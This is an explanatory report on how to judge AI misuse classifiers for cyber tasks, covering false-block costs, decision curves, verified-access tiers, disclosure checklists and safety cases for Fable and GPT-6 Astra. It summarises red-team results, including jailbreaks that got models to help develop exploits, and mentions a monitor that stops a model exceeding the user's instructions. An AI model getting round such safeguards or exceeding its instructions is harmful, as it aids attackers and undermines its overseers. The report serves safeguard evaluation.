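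Even if Fable 5.1 adds nothing to Opus 4.8, an attacker blocked by Fable's classifiers may still get useful help from Opus 4.8. In June, Anthropic's automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of its tasks. "No uplift over Opus 4.8" means only that releasing Fable did not make matters worse for defenders.

A stronger test would use disguised tasks and compare how many testers complete with a weaker model alone and how many they complete with both that model and Fable 5.1, with its safeguards on. If they completed 20 of 100 tasks with the weaker model and 26 of 100 with both, the apparent uplift would be six percentage points, but chance could easily produce that difference. To detect a true six-point difference reliably, testers would need nearly 800 independent tasks in each condition. They could use fewer by testing the same tasks in both conditions, which removes the variation in difficulty.

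## How many false blocks are worth accepting?

In the example of 10 million sessions, Classifier A blocks 624 harmless sessions for each harmful one, so its positive predictive value is 0.16%. If a false block delays a programmer by one minute and a correct block keeps a hospital's computers running, 624 false blocks could be worth accepting for each correct one. A positive predictive value below 1% is therefore not enough to show that the developer has set the classifier badly.

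### Comparing the two costs

Let C_fp be the cost of a false block and C_fn the cost of a miss. If an exchange has probability p of being harmful, letting it through costs pC_fn on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)C_fp. Blocking is cheaper when pC_fn is larger than (1 − p)C_fp, which means

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false block, for example, the developer should block any exchange with more than a 1% chance of being harmful.

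Doctors use the same rule. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A threshold of 50% would mean that he considered them equally bad. Few people would consider a break-in and an interrupted coding session equally bad, so there is no reason to require that half of a misuse classifier's triggers be correct.

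For Classifier A, blocking is worthwhile on average only if stopping one harmful session does more good than 624 false blocks do harm. Suppose a block lowers an attacker's chance of success by four percentage points, as in the earlier example of uplift, and a successful attack does $250,000 of damage. Each correct block then prevents an average of $10,000 of damage, or about $16 per false block. The classifier is therefore worth running if the average false block costs less than $16, which is plausible if users lose a minute but not if they lose an afternoon.

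The calculation uses $10,000 rather than $250,000 because most of the damage would have happened anyway. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) makes the same adjustment for a drug that gives 1% of patients a side effect as bad as a heart attack. If the drug prevents one heart attack in ten, it is worth taking only for patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevents two in ten, the threshold falls to 5%. A classifier whose blocks rarely stop an attack likewise needs a higher threshold.

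### The marginal request

A classifier can be worth running overall and still block too much. In the bell-curve model used earlier to compare two thresholds, the original classifier blocks every session that scores above 1.64. The table splits those sessions into two bands.

| Score | Harmful sessions blocked | Harmless sessions blocked | Harmless per harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2.05 | 828 | 199,980 | 242 |
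| 1.64 to 2.05 | 84 | 299,970 | 3,571 |
| All blocked sessions | 912 | 499,950 | 548 |

Suppose stopping one harmful session is worth 1,000 false blocks. The classifier is within that limit on average, with 548 false blocks per harmful session stopped, but the lower band far exceeds it, with 3,571. The developer should raise the threshold to at least 2.05, even though 84 more harmful sessions would get through. If stopping one is worth 10,000 false blocks, the developer should keep blocking the lower band as a safety margin.

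A developer should therefore judge a blocking threshold by whether the least suspicious request it blocks is worth blocking. To do that, the developer must estimate the chance that this request is harmful, and a classifier's raw score may be a poor estimate. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges gives a new exchange a 90% chance of being harmful. Even if that is accurate for the training mix, the chance is only about 0.09% in traffic where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false block, the developer should let this exchange through.

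### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a way to put both kinds of cost into one figure, called *net benefit*. In the symbols of the trigger-rate equation, it is

net benefit = πs − w(1 − π)(1 − c), where w = C_fp / C_fn

Unlike the trigger rate, which adds false alarms to correct blocks, net benefit gives the false alarms a weight and subtracts them. If stopping one harmful session is worth 1,000 false blocks, Classifier A's net benefit per 10 million sessions is

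800 − 499,200 / 1,000 ≈ 301

It is as useful as a classifier that stopped 301 harmful sessions and never raised a false alarm.

A *decision curve* shows the net benefit over a range of weights, alongside the net benefit of blocking nothing and of blocking everything. For Fable, blocking everything would mean sending every session to Opus 4.8.

| False blocks worth accepting to stop one harmful session | Block nothing | Classifier A | Block everything |
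|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | −4,192 | −98,990 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 301 | −8,999 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 750 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 795 | 900 |

Classifier A is the best of the three policies if stopping one harmful session is worth between 624 and about 47,500 false blocks. If it is worth less, the developer should block nothing. If it is worth more, the 200 sessions that Classifier A misses do so much damage that the developer would do better not to offer the model at all.

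Nobody knows how many false blocks are worth accepting, but a decision curve shows whether disagreement about the number affects which policy to choose. Someone who would accept 2,000 false blocks and someone who would accept 20,000 should both prefer Classifier A to the other two policies, though they might disagree about where to set its threshold.

### The cost to defenders

False blocks harm some users far more than others, and an average harm per false block doesn't show this. SecurityWeek's *Industry Reactions to Claude Fable 5* collected comments from security companies in June 2026. Varin Khera, a co-founder of SECStrike.ai, said that his company's legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards much more often than the 5% figure had led it to expect. He said defenders were losing the model "precisely when their work demands it most", because terms central to routine defensive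 work, such as CVEs (the catalogue entries for known vulnerabilities), often caused a fallback.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs complained about the price, because Fable cost twice as much per token as Opus, yet Opus answered the security questions. He was doing complex offensive work on the older Opus 4.6, which he said had no cyber classifier and no mandatory data retention.

False blocks also interrupted programmers reviewing their own code, because writing secure code involves looking for flaws in it. The classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report made these interruptions more common.

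Some of the harm from false blocks falls on people who never use the model, so a developer that counts only the user's inconvenience will set its threshold too low. If one false block in 10,000 leaves a flaw unpatched and this leads to a $250,000 break-in, the average false block does $25 of damage, before counting anyone's lost time. That would exceed the $16 at which Classifier A stops being worthwhile. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, and the true rate may be far lower, since a defender can usually fall back on another model.

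In an open letter that June, security experts opposed the government's export controls and asked officials to restore access to Fable. They called the model's protections "aggressive" but didn't ask Anthropic to loosen them. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block fable access* reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the group, and that 126 people had signed by the time of the article.

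The letter's signatories argued that coders and security teams need AI to fix flaws faster than adversaries can find them. They also argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they are right, blocking does less to stop attackers and less to hinder defenders, because both can use other models. Zack Korman, a co-founder of the security startup Embroidery, said the signatories' statements contradicted each other. He also pointed out that most defenders would still lack access to Mythos's cyber abilities if the government lifted its controls.

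### The case for a wide margin

Anthropic accepts more false blocks to miss fewer harmful requests, and the cost rule supports this if misses do enough damage. The average damage prevented by a correct block may also depend on a few disasters. If 999 of 1,000 correct blocks each prevent $1,000 of damage and the last prevents $10 million, the average is about $11,000. A developer that looked only at typical cases would use $1,000 instead and set its threshold about 11 times too high.

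The margin is harder to justify if it mainly stops people who would have done little damage. Etay Maor of Cato Networks told SecurityWeek that the protections would stop many opportunistic attackers but were "speed bumps rather than barricades" for those with time and resources. Anthropic also uses other safeguards, including later analysis of misuse patterns. If these safeguards stop half of the missed attacks before they do damage, the average miss does half as much harm, and the classifier's threshold should be about twice as high.

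In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz responds to the complaints by arguing that Anthropic was not going to give everyone the unrestricted model, so the practical alternative to falling back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus 100% of the time. Anyone who disliked Fable's restrictions could still use Opus 4.8. In decision-curve terms, he is comparing the classifier with blocking everything.

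This is a good argument for releasing Fable with its classifiers, but it does not show that 5% was the right rate. A policy can be much better than blocking everything and still block some requests that are not worth blocking. Mowshowitz himself wants Anthropic to reduce the rate to 1% and then to 0.1%, though he accepts that this is hard. Anthropic has since reported large reductions. The argument also barely applies to a specialist whose requests nearly always trigger the classifier, because that person was using Opus before the launch and still is.

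Anthropic could also have blocked fewer requests by hiding its interventions, as it first did with the safeguard against developing competing models. It reversed that decision within 48 hours of the complaints and warned that visible safeguards would cause more false positives, because users can test them and learn to get around them. Mowshowitz thinks the reversal was right, because a hidden safeguard that affects 0.03% of requests can make many other users suspect that it has degraded their answers too. He would rather have a visible safeguard that triggers ten times as often.

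### How fallback changes the costs

With fallback, a user who is wrongly blocked is interrupted but otherwise loses only the difference between the two models' answers. Krell cites scores of 80.3% for Fable 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. Refusing such a task takes away an 80.3% chance of success, while sending it to Opus lowers that chance by 11.1 percentage points. On that measure, fallback avoids about 86% of the loss. It may avoid less when the switch comes halfway through a long task, and it doesn't help users of programs whose developers haven't set it up.

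An attacker gets the weaker model's answer too, so a correct block also prevents less harm. The invented figures below illustrate both effects, using Classifier A's ratio of 624 false blocks to each correct one.

| | Refusal | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false block | $20 | $3 |
| Harm prevented by a correct block | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Chance of harm above which to block | 0.20% | 0.07% |
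| Net value per harmful session blocked | −$2,480 | $2,128 |

In this case, fallback makes the classifier worth running when it would otherwise do more harm than good, and it justifies a wider safety margin. The result would reverse if Opus were nearly as useful to attackers as Fable, because a correct block would then prevent less harm. If it prevented only $1,000 of harm, the 624 false blocks would outweigh that benefit at a cost of $1,872.

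### Verified users

A developer can also reduce false blocks by finding out who its users are. Suppose users ask for an exploit in 10,000 sessions a month, and 500 of those sessions come from intruders. If a false block costs a professional $200 of work and a correct block prevents $10,000 of harm, the developer should block any session with more than about a 2% chance of being harmful. The developer then offers identity checks, and most of the professionals pass.

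| | Everyone together | Verified | Not verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Sessions from intruders | 500 | 8 | 492 |
| Chance of harm | 5% | 0.1% | 24.6% |
| Better decision | Block | Allow | Block |

Without the checks, the developer should block all 10,000 sessions, including 9,500 from professionals. With the checks, it can allow 7,992 of those professional sessions, but it also misses eight more cases of misuse. The value of its blocks, minus the cost of the false ones, rises from $3.1 million to about $4.6 million. The two groups may send identical requests, but their base rates of misuse differ, so the developer can require stronger evidence before it blocks a verified user.

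Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic expanded in October 2026, divides approved users into three tiers.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware; confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests; developing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
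| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Some activities remain prohibited in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic. Anthropic also warns that its classifiers will sometimes block work that a user's tier allows.

Identity checks are also a screening test. Suppose 1,000 organisations apply, 20 of them are fronts for attackers, and the reviewers reject 90% of the fronts and 5% of the honest applicants. The reviewers would approve two fronts and turn away 49 honest organisations.

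An approved attacker may also do more damage than an ordinary one, because the programme gives access to Mythos with fewer safeguards. In the exploit-request example, if each of the eight sessions run by verified intruders did more than about $200,000 of preventable harm, blocking the whole verified group would be right after all.

An honest organisation can also lose control of its access. Someone who steals a verified account benefits from its low base rate, at least until the developer notices. This is presumably why Anthropic requires approved organisations to replace API keys at least every seven days, and why Defense Access will stop allowing the keys on 15 December. Red Team Access also requires background checks, but an employee who passes one can still attack a system without permission. In-house red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test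 in advance, but the model cannot verify that approval during a session.

Other errors affect legitimate defenders, because an honest and competent applicant can still fail to qualify. An independent researcher who writes exploits can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two testers with offensive security certificates. Anthropic also considers whether a government could compel an applicant to share its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

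People who remain unverified may face more blocks than before. In the example, the chance that an unverified exploit request is harmful rises from 5% to nearly 25%, so the developer has more reason to block the 1,508 professionals still in that group. Selective access also means that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes.

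Some defenders can get help without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert, and can't instruct the model themselves. This reduces the harm from a miss without lowering the base rate, since an attacker who gets into such a product can't simply ask it for an exploit. This kind of access doesn't help penetration testers, who need the exploit.

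## What would a developer have to publish for outsiders to judge a classifier?

Customers and regulators can't read a developer's logs, so they have to judge its classifiers from what it publishes. Eight items would give them most of the information they need. The table shows example values for an invented classifier that screens 10 million sessions a month.

| Item | Example entry | Question it answers |
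|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate, with its unit and population | 5% of 10 million sessions in the chat app and coding agent | How often does the classifier interrupt people? |
| False positive rate on a described sample of harmless traffic | 4% of ordinary coding sessions; 35% of sessions spent patching flaws | Who bears the false blocks? |
| Sensitivity by category, with intervals | Exploit development: 194 of 200 blocked, or 97% (94% to 99%) | Does the classifier recognise known kinds of misuse? |
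| Estimated misses in unblocked traffic | 200 sessions, but possibly 2,800, against 800 correct blocks | How much real misuse gets through? |
| Results against adaptive attackers, by effort | 25 teams tried for 40 hours each; two found a universal jailbreak, after 22 and 31 hours | How long does the protection last? |
| Severity of known breaks | One low, one moderate | How much harm could a break do? |
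| Response times | Median of 4 days from report to fix; longest 19 days | How long can attackers use a break? |
| Versions tested | Classifier 3.2, under the policy of 1 October | Do the other results apply to the current product? |

Outsiders would learn much more from false positive rates broken down by type of work than from a single rate for all traffic. In this example, the classifier interrupts people who patch flaws almost nine times as often as other programmers. A single rate would add almost nothing to the trigger rate, since the two are nearly equal when misuse is rare.

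Readers can also compare the published figures with each other. The classifier blocks 97% of the test exchanges about exploit development, but it stops only an estimated 80% of harmful sessions in live traffic (800 of 1,000). Real attackers may disguise their requests better than the people who wrote the test, or the classifier may be weaker in other categories.

A developer would have to identify the classifier version tested as well as the model, because developers can change the classifiers while the model stays the same. Fable 5 got a new cyber classifier about three weeks after its launch, so earlier test results no longer described the product. A new model can also lose protection that the previous one had. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found jailbreak resistance had regressed in its November models and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk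 requests.

### The checklist for medical tests

Medical researchers already have a standard list of what to report about a test. *STARD 2015*, by Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, lists 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test's accuracy should include. STARD stands for Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, and the first version appeared in 2003. The list covers the setting and the participants in detail because sensitivity and specificity "are not fixed test properties".

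Many of the items need little change for a misuse classifier.

| What a medical study should report | Equivalent for a misuse classifier |
|---|---|
| Whether participants were a random, consecutive or convenience series | Whether the test exchanges came from random traffic, flagged traffic or staff |
| Whether the people judging the true condition knew the test result | Whether graders knew which exchanges the classifier had blocked |
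| Whether researchers chose the cut-off in advance | Whether the developer set the blocking threshold before the test |
| How researchers handled unclear and missing results | How many sessions reviewers could not resolve or the developer had not stored |
| How severe the disease was in those who had it | How many harmful exchanges were disguised, and how many were severe |
| Which other conditions the remaining participants had | Which kinds of legitimate work the harmless sample contained |

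The second row guards against grader bias. A grader who sees that the classifier blocked an exchange may be more inclined to call it harmful. If a grader always agreed with the classifier, the classifier's measured sensitivity would be 100%, however much misuse it missed.

STARD also includes a diagram that accounts for every participant. A developer could publish a similar diagram for its search of unblocked traffic. For example, it might sample 10,000 sessions, find that 2,000 have no stored transcript, review the other 8,000 and leave 40 unresolved. Readers would know that "no misuse found" applied to 7,960 sessions rather than 10,000.

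Other items don't carry over, because attackers, unlike tumours, can adapt to a published study. Bossuyt and colleagues ask researchers to describe the test in enough detail for others to replicate it, define its cut-off and say where to find the full protocol. These details help medical researchers check a result, but for a misuse classifier they would also help people get past it.

Confidence intervals are less informative too. An interval of 94% to 99% accounts for chance in which exchanges were tested, but not for a jailbreak that someone finds next week. If the jailbreak spreads, sensitivity could fall to 50% even though the original study was sound. STARD was also not designed for people who take the same test hundreds of times until they get the result they want. A developer therefore has to add the attackers' effort and its own response times to the list.

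A checklist may not change much by itself. Two dozen journals published the 2003 version, and studies afterward reported an average of only 1.4 more items. AI developers publish their own system cards, so no journal editor can send one back for a missing item.

### Starting from a requirement

A developer could report all eight items without saying what results would be good enough. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from 2025, sets out a five-step process that begins with that question:

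1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with third parties either collecting it or assessing it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and justify the decision.

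AISI also sees value in having outsiders review the justification and in publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

A developer would have to publish a requirement for its safeguards that is specific enough for them to fail. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said its safeguards focused on "making malicious use at scale harder", an aim that almost any safeguard would meet. OpenAI's requirement for GPT-6 Astra is much clearer. The safeguards must robustly prevent malicious actors from using Astra to develop exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. If someone used a jailbreak to develop one such exploit, that would be strong evidence that the safeguards had fallen short.

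### From red-team hours to expected harm

If testers need 30 hours to break a classifier, whether that is enough protection depends on how long real attackers would keep trying and what they could do afterwards. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example, worked out with several collaborators, as one way to connect test results to decisions about release.

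The example is a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. An inability case is an argument that the model can't do anything dangerous enough to matter. Once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer needs a control case, an argument that its safeguards keep the risk low.

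Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build a control case for a hypothetical developer. It gets from testers' hours to expected harm in six steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help an attacker would need.
2. Testers try to get those requests answered. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the model without safeguards, and records how many requests each tester has fulfilled after a given time.
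3. The developer adds time for account bans. The testers keep their accounts, but whenever the system would have banned them, they lose the time that a separate team needed to get around the identity checks.
4. Experts estimate an attacker's chance of success after a given amount of time, both without the model and with a version that has no safeguards.
5. The developer adds the time spent evading safeguards to the time that the attacker would have needed with the unprotected model.
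6. Experts estimate how many people attempt such an attack each year, how long they will persist and how much damage a success does. From these figures the developer calculates the expected harm, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without the model.

Step 5 is the link between the test and the real world. If an attacker makes Q requests per hour and needs E(r) hours to get r requests past the safeguards, then

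p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre(t) is the chance of success after t hours with the unprotected model, and p_post(t) is the chance with the safeguards on. The attacker has the same chance of success as before but reaches it later. With a attempts per year, D damage per success and f(t) for the distribution of time that attackers will spend, step 6 becomes

expected harm = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

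In an invented example, 1,000 people attempt an attack each year, and evading the safeguards triples the time they need. Someone willing to spend 300 hours then gets only as far as they would have in 100 hours without them.

| Hours the attacker will spend | Attackers | Success without the model | Success with the model, no safeguards | Success with the model and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
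| 100 | 700 | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 300 | 200 | 4% | 20% | 5% |
| 900 | 100 | 15% | 40% | 20% |
| Successful attacks | | 30 | 115 | 37 |

The model would cause 85 extra attacks a year without safeguards and seven with them. At $250,000 per attack, the safeguards reduce the expected extra damage per year from about $21 million to $1.75 million. The developer can compare the $1.75 million with a limit it set beforehand, and release the model only if the expected damage is below that limit.

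The result depends heavily on experts' guesses. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. They try to ensure that any errors overstate the risk rather than understate it. For example, their testers are more skilled than the attackers, earn large sums for evading the safeguards and own no shares in the developer. But the attackers in their model are novices with less than $30,000, whereas OpenAI also considers well-resourced attackers when it assesses cyber risk.

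For cyberattacks, the weakest assumption is that harm develops slowly enough for the developer to react. The calculation includes the time each attacker needs to evade the safeguards, but that time drops to almost nothing once someone shares a universal jailbreak. The hypothetical developer therefore tests continuously and allows itself a month to fix any problem or restrict access. In one simulation, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appears, so responding within a month is fast enough. Clymer and colleagues warn that this may not work for faster attacks, or for those that need only a few requests.

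Some cyberattacks could be that fast. In a supervised laboratory test, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra try to compromise a widely used browser without expert guidance. Astra had a working chain of exploits after 29 hours and adapted it to the official release in another 12. If a jailbreak gave attackers full use of such a model, some could finish an attack within the month. In the invented example, if everyone had the unprotected model's success rates for a single month, the year's extra attacks would almost double, from seven to between 13 and 14.

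Tests of what a model can do without safeguards are useful for step 4, but they don't measure the safeguards. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) turned off the cyber safeguards and had the models attack a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. Both models solved it, but AISI warns that the results don't apply to the public versions.

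### What OpenAI reports about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for Astra describes a design similar to Fable's. Fast classifiers check every conversation for cyber and biology topics, then pass what they flag to a "safety reasoner", a language model that sorts responses by type of threat and blocks the high-risk ones. In higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor the model's activations while it writes. If they detect a worrying pattern, the system pauses the answer until a separate check blocks it or lets it continue.

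The developer would therefore have to define which interruptions count toward Astra's trigger rate. Many pauses may end with the user getting the full answer, so counting those as triggers would make the rate too high. Astra also has a misalignment monitor, which can stop a task when the model itself seems to be exceeding the user's instructions. Those stops are not evidence of attempted misuse, so they belong in a separate count.

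OpenAI reports the performance of the two-stage system as a whole, which avoids the error of testing only the second stage. The test set, which experts checked, is deliberately hard. It combines borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations from OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in production. Scores on it therefore don't estimate sensitivity in live traffic.

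OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning monitor performed about as well as GPT-5.5's, so the improvement it claims for Astra probably comes mostly from other layers, such as the model's own refusals. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate in the cyber jailbreak test has a 95% interval of 88.4% to 94.4%, which is consistent with about 350 independent prompts. Half of the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which reduces the risk that Astra had simply learned the test.

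The sensitivity of the full system on these prompts could be much higher than 91.5%. It would be 99.2% if the monitors caught 90% of the prompts that Astra failed to refuse, but still 91.5% if they caught none of them. Only a test of all the layers together can distinguish these cases.

The card also gives an idea of how much the restrictions hinder defenders. When asked to create exploits that demonstrate a flaw, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under its standard restrictions and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a more permissive setting for approved defenders. Astra was capable of at least 92% of the tasks, so the restrictions account for the gap of about 90 percentage points. For attack simulations, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

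### How complete are current disclosures?

The next table compares what Anthropic has published about Fable's cyber classifiers, mostly in the September card for Fable 5.1, with what OpenAI published about Astra the same month.

| Item | Anthropic, Fable | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate | Partial: under 5% of sessions at launch, with several subjects pooled; later only relative reductions | Absent: a warning that legitimate work may sometimes trigger the safeguards |
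| False positive rate | Partial: compares models on defensive coding | Partial: completion of defensive tasks, which also depends on the model's refusals |
| Sensitivity | Partial: perfect score on harmful categories, number of examples not stated | Published for the whole monitor on hard cases; model-only refusals with intervals |
| Misses in live traffic | Partial: a search up to August found no malicious cyber activity, with no estimate of what it missed | Absent |
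| Adaptive attackers, by effort | Published for several tests, with hours or attempts | Partial: computing time for some automated tests, no hours for outside firms |
| Severity of breaks | Partial: sorts the results of one outside test | Partial: explains how it assesses severity, but does not rate the new breaks |
| Response times | Partial: dates for one episode | Absent: a rapid-response team working around the clock, but no times |
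| Versions tested | Published for the model, with a description of policy changes | Published for the model, with examples of restricted work and a dated log of corrections to the card |

Neither company has published an estimate of how much misuse gets past its classifiers in live traffic. Such an estimate is hard to make and could have a very wide interval, but readers could at least see from it how uncertain the amount is.

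Four outside firms tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require that the model can still do the task. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and OpenAI then added mitigations. OpenAI measured one part of its automated testing at about 200,000 hours of computing on an A100-equivalent chip, but the card doesn't include the number of hours the firms worked, so readers can't tell whether the firms were less skilled or had less time.

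The companies also update their disclosures often. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, less than 11 weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. Google has described some of its methods in research papers, including the study of probes for Gemini.

### Secrecy and verification

Developers have a good reason to withhold some details. OpenAI's public account of Astra's safeguards summarises an internal report that also contains information that might help attackers. OpenAI's own testers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, which the company says made weaknesses easier to find. AISI had similar access when it found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6. Nobody has published a comparison with equally skilled testers who lacked that access, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

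Outside testers also have to keep their test items secret from developers, because a developer that knew the items could train its classifier to recognise them. According to techUK (2024), AISI planned to keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation.

These arguments justify hiding thresholds, test items and working jailbreaks, but not most of the eight items. An attacker gains little from knowing that a classifier interrupts 4% of coding sessions, or that a test used 200 examples rather than 20. Sensitivity by category is riskier to publish. If a developer reported that its classifier caught 99% of ransomware requests but only 70% of requests for help attacking industrial equipment, it would tell attackers where to look. The developer could instead publish results for broad groups and give the detailed breakdown only to government or independent testers. A long response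 time could also encourage attackers, but publishing the typical response time after the fixes were made would reveal no open weakness.

Confidential testing helps the public only if the testers can report what they found. The public learned of the US government's favourable view of Fable's safeguards from Anthropic. AISI could not confirm OpenAI's final fixes for GPT-5.5 because it had received a wrongly configured version. TechUK reports that AISI would publish only selected results and did not intend its evaluations to certify safety. A tester should be able to choose its own test cases, check that it has the version customers use, and publish its overall findings without the developer's approval.

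Private testing firms have a further conflict of interest, because the developer pays them and may hire them again. STARD addresses this problem in medicine by asking researchers to disclose a study's funders and their role. Researchers can also register a study before it begins, which makes it harder to leave out unwelcome results. A developer could do this confidentially by giving an outside body its test plan, threshold and criteria for success before the test starts. That body could then tell the public whether the developer followed the plan and reported every result, without revealing anything that would help an attacker.
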